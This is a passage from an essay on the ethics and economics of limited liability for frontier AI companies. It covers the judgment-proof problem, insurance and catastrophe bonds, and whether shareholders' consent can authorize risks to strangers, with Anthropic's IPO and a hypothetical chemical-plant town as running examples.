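For example, suppose a factory fire does $100 million of damage to the neighbours, and the owner has $30 million in assets and $20 million of insurance. The neighbours recover $50 million and bear the other $50 million. If the fire had done $1 billion of damage, they would still recover $50 million and bear the other $950 million.

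Victims often get less than this, because they share the assets with the company's other creditors and come after lenders who hold collateral. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville put $1.7 billion, most of its value, into a trust for its victims. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* reports that by 1991 the trust had used up the money on 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and that the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. Victims can also be underpaid without a bankruptcy. If a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion, since they could collect only $3 billion even if they won in court.

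Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and the share offering then added about $91.6 billion. The company's $1.5 trillion market value is far larger, but it mostly reflects the future profits investors expect, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever money was left.

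### The judgment-proof problem

A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this affects how careful people are before an accident, as well as who pays afterwards. An owner with $30,000 has the same financial reason to avoid an accident costing $100,000 as one costing $30,000, because either would take everything the owner has.

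In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident causes harm *H*, the best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral party with no insurance and assets *A* smaller than *H* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead. It gains less than society does from each reduction in the probability of an accident, so it spends too little on care.

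Suppose a safety device costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of the $100,000 accident from 5% to 3%. It prevents $2,000 of expected harm, so society gains if the owner buys it. But the owner's expected loss falls by only 2% of $30,000, or $600, so the owner doesn't buy it.

The same reasoning can lead a company into a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A judgment-proof party also has less reason to insure itself. If the owner with $30,000 bought a policy covering the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the owner could not have paid.

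The safety device example assumes strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the device, an owner who buys it owes nothing after an accident, while an owner without it expects to pay 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so the $1,000 device is now worth buying. A negligence rule can therefore lead some people who could never pay in full to take proper care, but only if courts can tell what proper care is, which is much easier for a factory than for a new kind of AI model.

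Judgment-proof parties may also take the wrong precautions. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* finds that they may favour precautions that make an accident less likely over those that make it less severe. If liability for 10 million deaths would bankrupt an AI company, its shareholders would save nothing by reducing an accident's death toll from 100 million to 10 million.

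### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, though the first matches Anthropic's value at the offer price. A company's shareholders have $1.5 trillion at stake. If the company succeeds, they gain $3 trillion and the public gains $10 trillion, for instance from cheaper goods and new medicines. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. At $10 million per life, *H* is $1,000 trillion. The company has no insurance, and the shareholders' whole $1.5 trillion reaches the victims, which is a generous assumption.

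| | Success | Catastrophe | Expected result at a 2% chance of catastrophe | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders' money | +$3 trillion | −$1.5 trillion | +$2.91 trillion | 67% |
| Public | +$10 trillion | −$998.5 trillion | −$10.17 trillion | 1.0% |
| Society as a whole | +$13 trillion | −$1,000 trillion | −$7.26 trillion | 1.3% |

The shareholders have a 98% chance of gaining $3 trillion and a 2% chance of losing $1.5 trillion, so their expected gain is $2.94 trillion minus $0.03 trillion, or $2.91 trillion. Society's expected gain is 98% of $13 trillion, or $12.74 trillion, and its expected loss is 2% of $1,000 trillion, or $20 trillion. The shareholders' $1.5 trillion does not add to society's loss, because the victims receive it.

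The break-even chance of catastrophe is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. For shareholders, that is 3 ÷ 4.5, or 67%. For society, it is 13 ÷ 1,013, or about 1.3%. If the actual chance is between the two, shareholders expect to profit from a project that society should reject.

The same gap appears in decisions about safety. Suppose further testing would cost the shareholders $100 billion and cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The lower risk would be worth $45 billion to them, which is 1% of the $4.5 trillion difference between success and failure, so they would be better off skipping the tests. Society would gain a little over $10 trillion from the tests, about a hundred times what they cost.

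So far this example has counted only the shareholders' money, but they could also die. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 2% chance of 100 million deaths gives each person about a 1 in 4,100 chance of dying. If a life is valued at $10 million, that risk is an expected loss of about $2,440. An equal share of the public's expected gain is worth about $1,200, so a person without shares has an expected net loss of about $1,240.

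Someone with $10,000 in shares faces the same danger but expects to make $19,400 on the shares, which leaves them about $18,200 ahead after accounting for that danger. Roughly $640 in shares would be enough to break even. Sharing the danger may matter morally, but it barely changes this investor's financial incentive.

### What the figures leave out

The most serious omission is that money cannot compensate the dead in the way it can leave the owner of a wrecked car as well off as before. Courts can order payments to relatives for their own loss. In the example, $1.5 trillion comes to $15,000 for each death. Even if the company could pay the full $1,000 trillion, 100 million people would still be dead, and after an extinction there would be nobody to receive the money.

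Economists derive figures like the $10 million from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure doesn't measure what a life is worth to the person living it, and it doesn't imply that any of these people would agree to die for $10 million.

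The method gives odd results when the risk to each person is large. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% chance of it would cost each person an expected $200,000. The investor with $10,000 in shares would then be about $179,000 worse off, but anyone with more than about $102,000 in shares would still have an expected gain. Few people would consider that gain a good reason to accept a 2% chance of dying along with everyone they know.

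Adding up gains and losses also lets one person's profit cancel out another's death. The total ignores future generations, and it treats the probability as known and the public's gains as evenly spread. Those gains could also be much larger than $10 trillion, which is equivalent to saving one million lives at $10 million each. If AI-designed medicines saved 100 million lives, society's break-even chance would rise from 1.3% to about 50%. The shareholders' break-even chance would stay at 67%, because it doesn't depend on how many other people live or die.

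### Should shareholders pay for harm to strangers?

Banks and suppliers know about limited liability, so a bank can charge a risky company more interest or refuse to lend, and a supplier can ask for cash in advance. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep the rule for these creditors, but they object to applying it to strangers, who never agreed to the limit and cannot charge for it.

Hansmann and Kraakman would instead make shareholders pay for harm the company cannot cover, in proportion to their holdings. In their example, a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company and two penniless hoteliers own the rest. A fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor would owe $10 million under their rule, but could owe the whole $200 million under the rule that usually applies to partners in a firm. Shareholders could not escape liability by selling after a disaster, because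 the debt would fall on whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first knew that claims were very likely, whichever came first. Investors would pay less for shares in dangerous companies, which would give managers a reason to reduce the danger.

Easterbrook and Fischel defend limited liability by arguing that it makes large companies possible. Investors can put small sums into many businesses without watching every manager or worrying about whether other shareholders are rich enough to pay their part. All shares can trade at one price. Managers can also take on risky but worthwhile projects, because one failure won't ruin an owner with a diversified portfolio. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that strangers bear some risk without being paid for it, but argue that this risk stays small because companies have their own reasons to insure.

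Proportional liability answers part of this defence, because no shareholder would have to pay another's portion. Collecting the money is a more serious problem. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledged that two law professors had taken up their challenge to defend the existing rule. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that individual states would lack the power to enforce the proposal against shareholders elsewhere, although Congress could adopt it. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares would move to investors whom the courts could not easily reach.

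LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that proportional liability could require thousands of lawsuits. LoPucki would instead hold the people who control a company liable, even if they own no shares. At Anthropic, that might mean the co-founders. This would give them a strong personal reason to be careful, but they could not pay for a catastrophe either.

Hansmann and Kraakman assume that even a catastrophic judgment would rarely exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. At that limit, an investor with $5,000 in its shares would owe $25,000. Someone with a $100,000 portfolio could pay that, though it would hurt. In the worked example, the harm is about 667 times the company's value. A holder of $10,000 in shares would owe almost $6.7 million, and the total bill would exceed all the household wealth in the world. Most shareholders would go bankrupt, and most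 of the harm would go uncompensated. But if a cyberattack did $5 trillion of damage, the holder of $10,000 in shares would owe about $23,000, and many shareholders could pay.

Full liability could also make shareholders too cautious. If they had to pay the whole $1,000 trillion, they would reject the project whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeded 0.3%, although society would benefit from it at any chance below 1.3%. The thresholds differ because shareholders would bear all the harm but receive only $3 trillion of the $13 trillion gain. Easterbrook and Fischel are right that liability can stop worthwhile projects.

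Hansmann and Kraakman still have the stronger argument about strangers, at least for disasters that shareholders could afford to pay for. Millon's *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* proposes a less drastic rule, under which shareholders would lose their protection if the company was likely to injure others and had not set aside a reasonable amount, through insurance or cash reserves, to compensate them. Millon objects to owners who use limited liability to take value from outsiders "without their consent and without compensation". Millon's rule and Easterbrook and Fischel's defence both depend heavily on whether a company can buy enough insurance.

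### The insurance gap

Anthropic warns that insurers may lack both the capacity and the expertise to cover an AI catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Much smaller losses have already exceeded the available insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that some of the company's indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, have no upper limit. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged at most $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although accounts of the amount differed. In the worked example, that would be $3 for each person killed.

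Insurers normally set prices from a record of past losses, but AI catastrophes have no such record. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) identify a deeper difficulty in *Dark Speculation*, which is that an insurer estimating total losses needs to know how often an event happens and how much it costs each time, and nobody can list all the ways AI might cause a disaster. Doctors testing a new drug, by contrast, can count cases of liver damage because they know what it looks like.

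Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that separate teams of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specifies the street corner and the wind direction. Doing the same for AI could make some risks easier to price, though insurers would still need enough money to pay the claims.

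### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Some legal scholars want strict liability for AI developers, which already applies to dangerous activities such as blasting. Victims would not have to prove which precaution was missing from a system that even its makers do not fully understand. Strict liability makes cases easier to win, but it does not increase *A* or *I*. In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof party may take less care under strict liability than under negligence, because being careful no longer frees it from paying.

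*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US courts judge negligence by asking what precautions are reasonable, which can be more than an industry usually takes. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, even though such boats commonly lacked one. An AI company could be negligent even if all its competitors were just as careless.

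Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed another way around the judgment-proof problem. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had money.

Compulsory liability insurance would make more money available to pay victims' claims. Shavell (2004) finds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, since they can charge reckless ones more. When insurers cannot observe this, customers have less to lose from an accident and may become less careful. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may then work better. For AI, insurers could check whether a company guards its models against theft, but would find it much harder to check whether the models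 are safe.

Compulsory insurance also can't exceed the amount that someone is able to provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance available to it, now about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues credit the cap with getting money to victims quickly, but note that it doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee some compensation but leave the public to bear the largest losses.

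As of late 2026, neither strict liability nor mandatory insurance applies to frontier AI developers in general. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, makes companies liable without fault for defective software, including AI, but victims must generally prove the defect. In the United States, victims still rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not make them strictly liable or require them to carry insurance.

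### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), published by AI Frontiers, proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly return. They get their money back at the end of the bond's term unless a defined event occurs, such as a court award or industry losses above a set amount, in which case some or all of the money pays for the damage.

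The yearly return would depend partly on independent assessments of the developer's safety, so safer companies would pay less. Under the proposal, investors would expect to lose about 2% of their money a year and would receive 10% to 14% in return. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could initially provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests this might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

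Such bonds could pay victims of a moderately large accident faster than a long bankruptcy would. They would cover little of the harm from the catastrophe in the worked example, where even $5 billion is only $50 for each person killed. The incentive also looks weak at first, because doubling a $10 million payment would barely affect a company that has just raised more than $90 billion.

AI Frontiers argues that the bonds would also make extinction less likely by encouraging safer behaviour, and that their price would show how dangerous investors think AI is. But extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so the price could reflect only the risk of disasters that leave people alive to collect the money.

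Catastrophe bonds, unlike ordinary shares, can move a financial loss from the victims to investors who agreed to bear it for a fee. The buyer of a bond agrees to give up a claim to repayment if the defined event happens, and that money can then go to people who would otherwise have borne the loss.

A promise to compensate victims cannot give the company permission to endanger them. Suppose a bystander had promised to pay the hospital bills of the pedestrian under Häggström's bridge if the taxi fell. The promise would help the pedestrian after an injury, though not if the car killed them, and the pedestrian would still not have agreed to stand beneath a falling car. Whether guaranteed compensation could ever justify such a risk without consent is a separate question.

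## Arguments that investors' agreement covers other people

Even if a promise of compensation cannot give a company permission to endanger strangers, its investors' agreement might. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 600 residents own a chemical plant, with one share each. All 600 vote to run it, knowing it has a 1% risk of an explosion that would kill everyone in the town. Their consent is free and informed, but the other 400 residents have not consented.

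Someone could argue that the vote settled the matter for all 1,000 by citing the owners' property rights, the danger they share, their numbers, the price of the plant or its benefit to the town. People can make the same five arguments about investors in a frontier AI company.

### Ownership

The plant belongs to the 600, so they are entitled to make many decisions about it themselves. They can sell it or close it without asking anyone, and nobody could run a business if every neighbour had to approve every decision. Owners may even leave some neighbours worse off. If the plant starts making soap and a soapmaker across the road loses her customers, the owners have cost her money without wronging her, because she had no claim to those customers. They would wrong her if the plant blew up and injured her, because she does have a claim not to be harmed in that way.

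The economist Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of the view that companies should do what their owners want, included this limit. He wrote that executives should follow the owners' desires while "conforming to the basic rules of the society", by which he meant both law and ethical custom (quoted in Hart and Zingales, 2017, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*).

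The House of Lords drew a similar line in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case that the legal scholar George Fletcher takes as a model in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Rylands built a reservoir on his own land, as he was entitled to do. The water broke through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Although the law did not hold Rylands responsible for his contractors' carelessness, the court still made him pay for the damage.

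Owning an asset gives people control over it but no power over strangers' claims. Investors therefore cannot give managers permission to override those claims, because they never had it themselves.

### Shared danger

The 600 owners live in the town and would die in the explosion too, just as Anthropic's investors and staff would die in an extinction. This deserves some weight, because people who expose their own children to a risk are probably sincere when they call it worth taking. They also have a personal reason to be careful, which a distant owner would lack. The 400 would be right to trust their neighbours more than a company based overseas.

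Sincere people can have terrible judgment. A drunk driver risks the same crash as the family in the oncoming car, and he may honestly believe that he is fit to drive. The danger to himself doesn't reliably keep him off the road, and it doesn't mean the family has agreed to the risk.

Fletcher's theory of accident law helps explain why. He calls a risk reciprocal when two parties expose each other to roughly the same degree of danger. Two planes flying in the same area do this, so neither pilot can complain about the ordinary risk of a collision. A plane flying over a house creates a nonreciprocal risk, because the people inside pose no comparable danger to the pilot. Fletcher argues that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk, and that anyone injured by a nonreciprocal risk is therefore entitled to compensation unless the person who created it has a good excuse.

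On this account, whether someone has a special complaint depends on what each party does to the other. The people in the house pose no danger to the pilot, so they have such a complaint even though the pilot would probably die in the crash too. In the town, the 600 expose one another to the explosion, so the risk is reciprocal among them, but the 400 expose nobody to a similar risk. If every household kept a drum of the same chemicals in its shed, the risk would be reciprocal across the whole town and nobody would have a special complaint, though keeping the drums would be very foolish.

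Anthropic and OpenAI may well impose reciprocal risks on each other, like the two pilots. Almost everyone else is like the people in the house below, who are exposed to the risk but don't impose a comparable one. Paying for a chatbot subscription adds a little to the company's revenue, but it creates far less danger than building the model.

Some legal scholars doubt that reciprocity matters in itself. They give more weight to who could have avoided the danger and who gains from it. In the town, these tests give the same result, since the 600 could shut the plant and they collect the profits.

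A more serious limitation is that Fletcher offers the victims compensation and not a veto. He accepts that society may often need to distribute risk unequally, and he doesn't think people who face more than their share can always stop the activity. His theory alone would let the owners run the plant as long as they paid for any injuries, though compensation would be little use to the 400 if they died.

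People who face equal danger also don't have equal reasons to accept it. The owners receive dividends, and the worked example of limited liability showed that even a small shareholding can outweigh an investor's share of the danger in financial terms. Apart from money, a 75-year-old who hopes AI will cure the diseases of old age might accept a risk that the parents of a newborn would refuse.

### Numbers

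The 600 owners make up 60% of the town, and a similar proportion of Americans own shares. The Investment Company Institute's *The United States at 250* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten households own shares, including those that invest through funds. In Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025), 62% of adults reported owning stock. If most people are shareholders, shareholders' agreement might seem close enough to the public's.

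Most of them own very little, though. Only 19.0% of US families held individual stocks directly in 2025, and the typical holding among them was $30,000, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that the poorer half of households held 1.1% of the total in the first quarter of 2026 and the next 40% held 11.6%, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. The richest 1% own more than half of all stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

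If every share carried one vote, the average household in the richest tenth would have nearly 400 times as many votes as the average household in the poorer half:

| US households by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds | Votes per household, if the poorer half's average is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richest 10% | About 87% | About 400 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | 13 |
| Poorer 50% | 1.1% | 1 |

Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*, gives a similar figure, 88%, for the richest tenth, and notes that it excludes retirement accounts. Including them would probably narrow the gap, but savers in pension funds rarely control the votes. If the plant's shares were as concentrated as American shares, the 100 richest residents could outvote the other 900 on how to run it.

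Worldwide, shareholders are even less representative. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so its shareholding households contain only about 2.5%. Nobody has precise figures for global share ownership, but in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) roughly estimates how unequal it is using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything. The worldwide coefficient for wealth is about 0.89, and Bostrom thinks that for shares it may be 0.90 to 0.92.

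Buyers of Anthropic's shares are also unlikely to have typical opinions about AI, because people who fear the company have a reason not to invest in it. Even a representative group could only show what everyone else thinks. The 400 would still have their own claims even if the 600 resembled them in age, income and temperament.

### Investors who own a slice of everything

A better version of the argument is that investors who own a small part of every company could protect the public by looking after their portfolios. They lose money when one company damages the rest, as the pension saver with 3% in Anthropic would. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, give the example of the retailer Costco, which uses antibiotics in raising chickens. This is profitable but helps to create antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and some shareholders might object because resistant infections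 reduce the profits of other companies they own.

Diversified investors would protect the public only from harms that reduce profits. A disease that killed a million subsistence farmers would barely affect an index fund. These investors' interests can also conflict with the public's, since someone who owns shares in all the airlines gains if the airlines stop competing on price. Hart and Zingales cite José Azar and colleagues, who estimated that common ownership had raised US air fares by 3% to 7%, and Patrick Dennis and colleagues, who dispute this. Weaker competition in AI might make companies hurry less, which would be good for safety, but customers would probably pay more.

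### Shareholders who care about other people

Shareholders may also care about strangers for the strangers' own sake. Hart and Zingales therefore think companies should pursue shareholder *welfare*, which includes shareholders' ethical concerns. They also think companies should let shareholders vote on important questions where profit and ethics conflict.

Friedman thought that a company should make as much money as possible and let shareholders give their own money to good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when the good cause is separate from the business, as a donation to charity is, but not when the business itself does damage that individuals cannot cheaply undo. For example, Costco's shareholders cannot use their dividends to make bacteria treatable again, and Anthropic's could not use theirs to reverse a catastrophe.

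Their model gives each shareholder a number, λ, between 0 and 1, for how much weight they put on other people's welfare compared with their own. Suppose that giving up the antibiotics would cost Costco 120 and bring health benefits worth 180. If three people own the company equally, each would lose 40. Other people would gain 180 in health, but the other two owners would lose 80 between them. An owner votes to stop using the antibiotics if

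−40 + λ(180 − 80) > 0,

which means that λ must be above 0.4. If 100 people own the company equally, each would lose only 1.2, and the condition becomes

−1.2 + λ(180 − 118.8) > 0,

so λ only has to be above about 0.02. When shareholders are numerous and their holdings are small, doing the right thing costs each of them almost nothing. A majority who care even slightly about strangers will then vote for any change whose benefits exceed its costs.

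There is some evidence that real shareholders behave this way. In 2021, shareholders of the chemical company DuPont cast 81% of their votes for a proposal to make the company report how much plastic it releases into the environment. But publishing a report costs far less than delaying a new AI model for six months.

The result also depends on how responsible a small shareholder feels. In their 2017 model, Hart and Zingales assumed that someone who owns a millionth of a company feels responsible for only a millionth of the harm it does. In their example, a company can make $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. A shareholder in that model votes for the clean option only if λ is above 5/6, however few shares they own. In the 2022 model, a shareholder with a tiny holding considers the whole $60, so almost any λ above zero would be enough. The protection strangers would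 get depends heavily on which assumption better describes people who own AI shares, and that is hard to know.

Even shareholders who care may not get their way. Hart and Zingales describe an "amoral drift", in which a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy a clean company for more than its current value. Each small shareholder sells, reasoning that their own decision won't affect the outcome, and the bidder then makes the company dirty. Changes in law and practice have made such takeovers much harder in the United States. Anthropic's founders could probably block one, but they could also outvote shareholders who wanted the company to be more careful.

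The 600 owners may close the plant out of kindness to their neighbours, which would make the other 400 residents safer. But if the owners think carefully about those residents and still vote to run the plant, the residents have not given their permission. However large λ is, the owners decide how much the other residents count.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom suggests widening ownership through an Open Global Investment model, in which one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. In one version, a single American company sells ordinary shares to anyone and shares with extra votes to citizens of countries that accept an agreement on responsible AI. No country could own more than a set limit, such as 20%. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" in an imperfect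 form. He says he is not highly confident in it but wants people to be able to compare it with other options.

Bostrom defends the fairness of open global investment by comparing it with nationalization. If the US government took over the development of AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the other 95.8% of the world's people would have none. That distribution has a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, which is more unequal than the 0.90 to 0.92 he gives for shares. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence each, but he thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf.

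This would be a reasonable argument for choosing his model over nationalization if votes were as widely spread as shares in general. At Anthropic they are not, because the founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. The comparison also covers only gains and influence. The risk of extinction has a Gini coefficient of zero, because everyone would lose their life. Even if the coefficient for ownership fell from 0.96 to 0.91, ownership would still be far more concentrated than that risk.

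Some critics object to rewarding founders and early investors who, in the critics' view, made the world more dangerous. Bostrom expects governments to tax the profits but wants them to promise that the taxes will never be confiscatory.

Bostrom wants powerful people in many countries to own shares so that they will defend the company against expropriation. This is one of the model's main attractions, but the same people would lose money from any safety rule that lowered the company's value. The host government would keep the power to ban unsafe products and even to halt development, but it might find it very difficult to use that power against the financial interests of its own elites and of foreign governments.

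Wide ownership would still be better than narrow ownership in some ways, because more people would share the profits and some would gain a small say. But a farmer in Malawi who could buy a share and chose not to would face the same danger as before.

### Price

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect customers to pay enormous sums for its models, and customers generally pay for things they want. The figure may understate how much customers benefit, since many would pay more than they are charged. A high valuation can therefore look like a sign that society wants the company to go ahead.

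According to Hart and Zingales, a company's value would equal its contribution to society if markets were complete and perfectly competitive and the company did no uncompensated harm to outsiders. If such a company vanished, its shareholders would lose exactly what it was worth and nobody else would be worse off.

The chemical plant fails the condition about harm. If it were safe, it might be worth $50 million. A 1% chance of losing it in an explosion reduces this by $500,000, so an investor from another town might pay $49.5 million. The explosion would also kill 1,000 people, so the same 1% chance means 10 expected deaths, or $100 million at $10 million per death. The expected deaths don't lower the price, because after an explosion the company would have nothing left to pay damages with.

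A government could correct this by charging the company in advance for the danger it creates. If the charge were $100 million, the plant would be worth less than nothing and the owners would close it. Frontier AI companies pay no such charge. Hart and Zingales accept that value would be a good guide if companies had to pay for all the harm they did, but they doubt that governments can arrange this for global problems such as climate change, because many governments would have to cooperate.

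People also influence the price in proportion to their money, so someone with no savings cannot affect it. A wealthy pessimist could sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less after a disaster, but could not collect on this bet after human extinction. The price therefore mostly reflects the opinions of people who expect the company to succeed, and these can change quickly. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, but this does not mean that the company's value to humanity grew by the same proportion that day.

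Demand for a product, however accurately measured, does not show that strangers have agreed to the danger of making it, just as a restaurant's long waiting list does not give it permission to put tables in a neighbor's garden.

### Benefit

Now suppose the plant makes a medicine that the whole town depends on, and 20 residents would die without it. Running the plant saves those 20 lives but causes 10 expected deaths. If nobody knows in advance who will need the medicine, each resident has a 2% chance of being saved by it and about a 1% chance of dying in the explosion. The 400 are then more likely to survive with the plant running, even though they own none of it.

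This is the best of the five arguments, and many people at AI companies sincerely believe something like it. But it gives the owners a good reason to run the plant, not the 400's permission. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would double a patient's chance of survival still has to ask the patient, who may care about things the surgeon didn't count. Some of the 400 might dread an explosion that killed their whole family at once more than they dread 20 separate deaths in a town that survived.

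Courts have sometimes separated the question of whether someone acted reasonably from the question of whether they must pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that he had acted reasonably, since leaving the dock would have been foolhardy. It still made the ship's owner pay, because the captain had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

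Fletcher contrasts this with another approach he finds in modern accident law, under which a victim has no right to compensation if the risk did society more good than harm. On that approach, the 400 would have no complaint about the plant, but the owners' vote would not be the reason. If saving 20 lives justifies exposing the 400 to the danger, it would do so even if the shareholders had been divided or a single person owned the plant. Someone who defends an AI company by its benefits should therefore make that case without relying on its investors' consent.

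### What the 400 have lost

Suppose the plant runs for 40 years and never explodes. The 400 have still lost something, even though nobody died. They lived with a 1% chance of being killed, and some may have sold their houses cheaply to escape it. They also lost the power to decide whether other people could gamble with their lives. If someone aims a gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, knowing it fires once in every 100 attempts, the neighbour has a serious complaint even if the gun doesn't fire and they sleep through it.

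The outcome might not change if the town voted by person instead of by share. If the 600 owners still voted for the plant, they would win by 600 to 400. But the other 400 residents would now have votes and could stop the plant by persuading 101 owners to join them. The owners would therefore have a reason to offer them something for their support, such as thicker walls, an alarm system or a share of the profits. And if 100 rich residents held most of the shares, voting by person would cut their part of the vote from about 87% to 10%.

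If each person had one vote, the result would also have the authority of a government's decision, so some of the 400 might accept it despite voting against it. If the explosion would also kill 5,000 people in the next valley, the town's vote would put them at risk without their agreement, as the shareholders' vote had done to the 400.

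## Whether buying shares is agreeing to endanger others

Suppose someone in a distant city buys a share in the chemical plant from one of its 600 owners. The buyer is too far away to be hurt by an explosion and can't give permission on behalf of anyone in the town. But they now own part of a plant that might kill 1,000 people, and they will make money if it keeps running. It is natural to say they have agreed to the danger, and people say the same of investors in AI companies.

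"Agreeing" can mean several things here. Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, imagines a burglar who has just left prison and needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. The burglar offers an investor a share of the loot. An investor who accepts might be agreeing in any of these senses:

- Waiving a claim: the investor gives up a right of their own, for instance by letting the burglar rob the investor's house too.
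- Authorizing an act: the investor appoints the burglar to steal on the investor's behalf.
- Contributing to an act: the investor's money makes the burglaries possible, or more likely.
- Endorsing an act or profiting from it: the investor approves of the burglaries, or just takes a cut.

### Why a buyer cannot waive someone else's claim

An investor can fully agree to a burglary, and even buy the crowbar, but the householder still has a right not to be burgled. The investor's agreement makes the burglary no less wrong, and it means the investor and the burglar are both to blame.

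A share purchase works the same way, because owning part of a company doesn't give anyone power over strangers' claims. Sandbu cites the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster, who calls this rule *nemo dat*, from the Latin for "nobody gives what they don't have".

Buying shares does not determine whether the company is justified in imposing the risk on others. It may make the buyer partly responsible, but only if the company is wrong to impose that risk.

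### The case that a warned buyer authorizes the danger

The philosopher Bruce Langtry gives the best argument that shareholders do more than hand over money in *The Ethics of Shareholding* (2002). He starts from what it means to appoint an agent. If Alice asks an agent to buy her a luxury car and the agent chooses a Jaguar, the agent still buys it on her behalf, even though she never authorized a Jaguar in particular.

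An agent's authority normally excludes illegal, immoral or unduly dangerous methods, even if nobody says so. A messenger who speeds and causes a crash was not necessarily speeding on the sender's behalf. But these limits don't always apply. If a crime boss sends someone to collect a debt, and everyone in the gang knows that its debt collectors use violence, the boss has authorized violence.

In a company, managers get their authority from the chief executive, who gets it from the board, which gets it from the shareholders. Langtry thinks it must come from each shareholder, because "the shareholders collectively" is not some further person who could appoint a board. Similarly, a court's ruling has the authority of the whole court and not just of the judges who voted for it. The argument then runs:

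1. It is generally wrong to let others carry out a sustained series of wrongs on your behalf if you can prevent this without violating their rights.
2. A company's board pursues its broad policies on behalf of each shareholder.
3. A small shareholder cannot stop the company, but anyone can avoid having it act on their behalf by not owning its shares.
4. It is therefore wrong to buy shares in a company engaged in sustained wrongdoing, unless you are able and willing to stop it.

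Anthropic's prospectus strengthens this argument. Buyers of most companies' shares could say they never authorized unduly dangerous methods, but someone who buys Anthropic's shares after reading its warnings about existential risk can hardly claim that their authorization had an unstated limit that excluded this danger. Langtry also holds that authorizing a goal means authorizing whatever it requires, so a buyer who wants Anthropic to build frontier models authorizes the risk that inevitably comes with building them.

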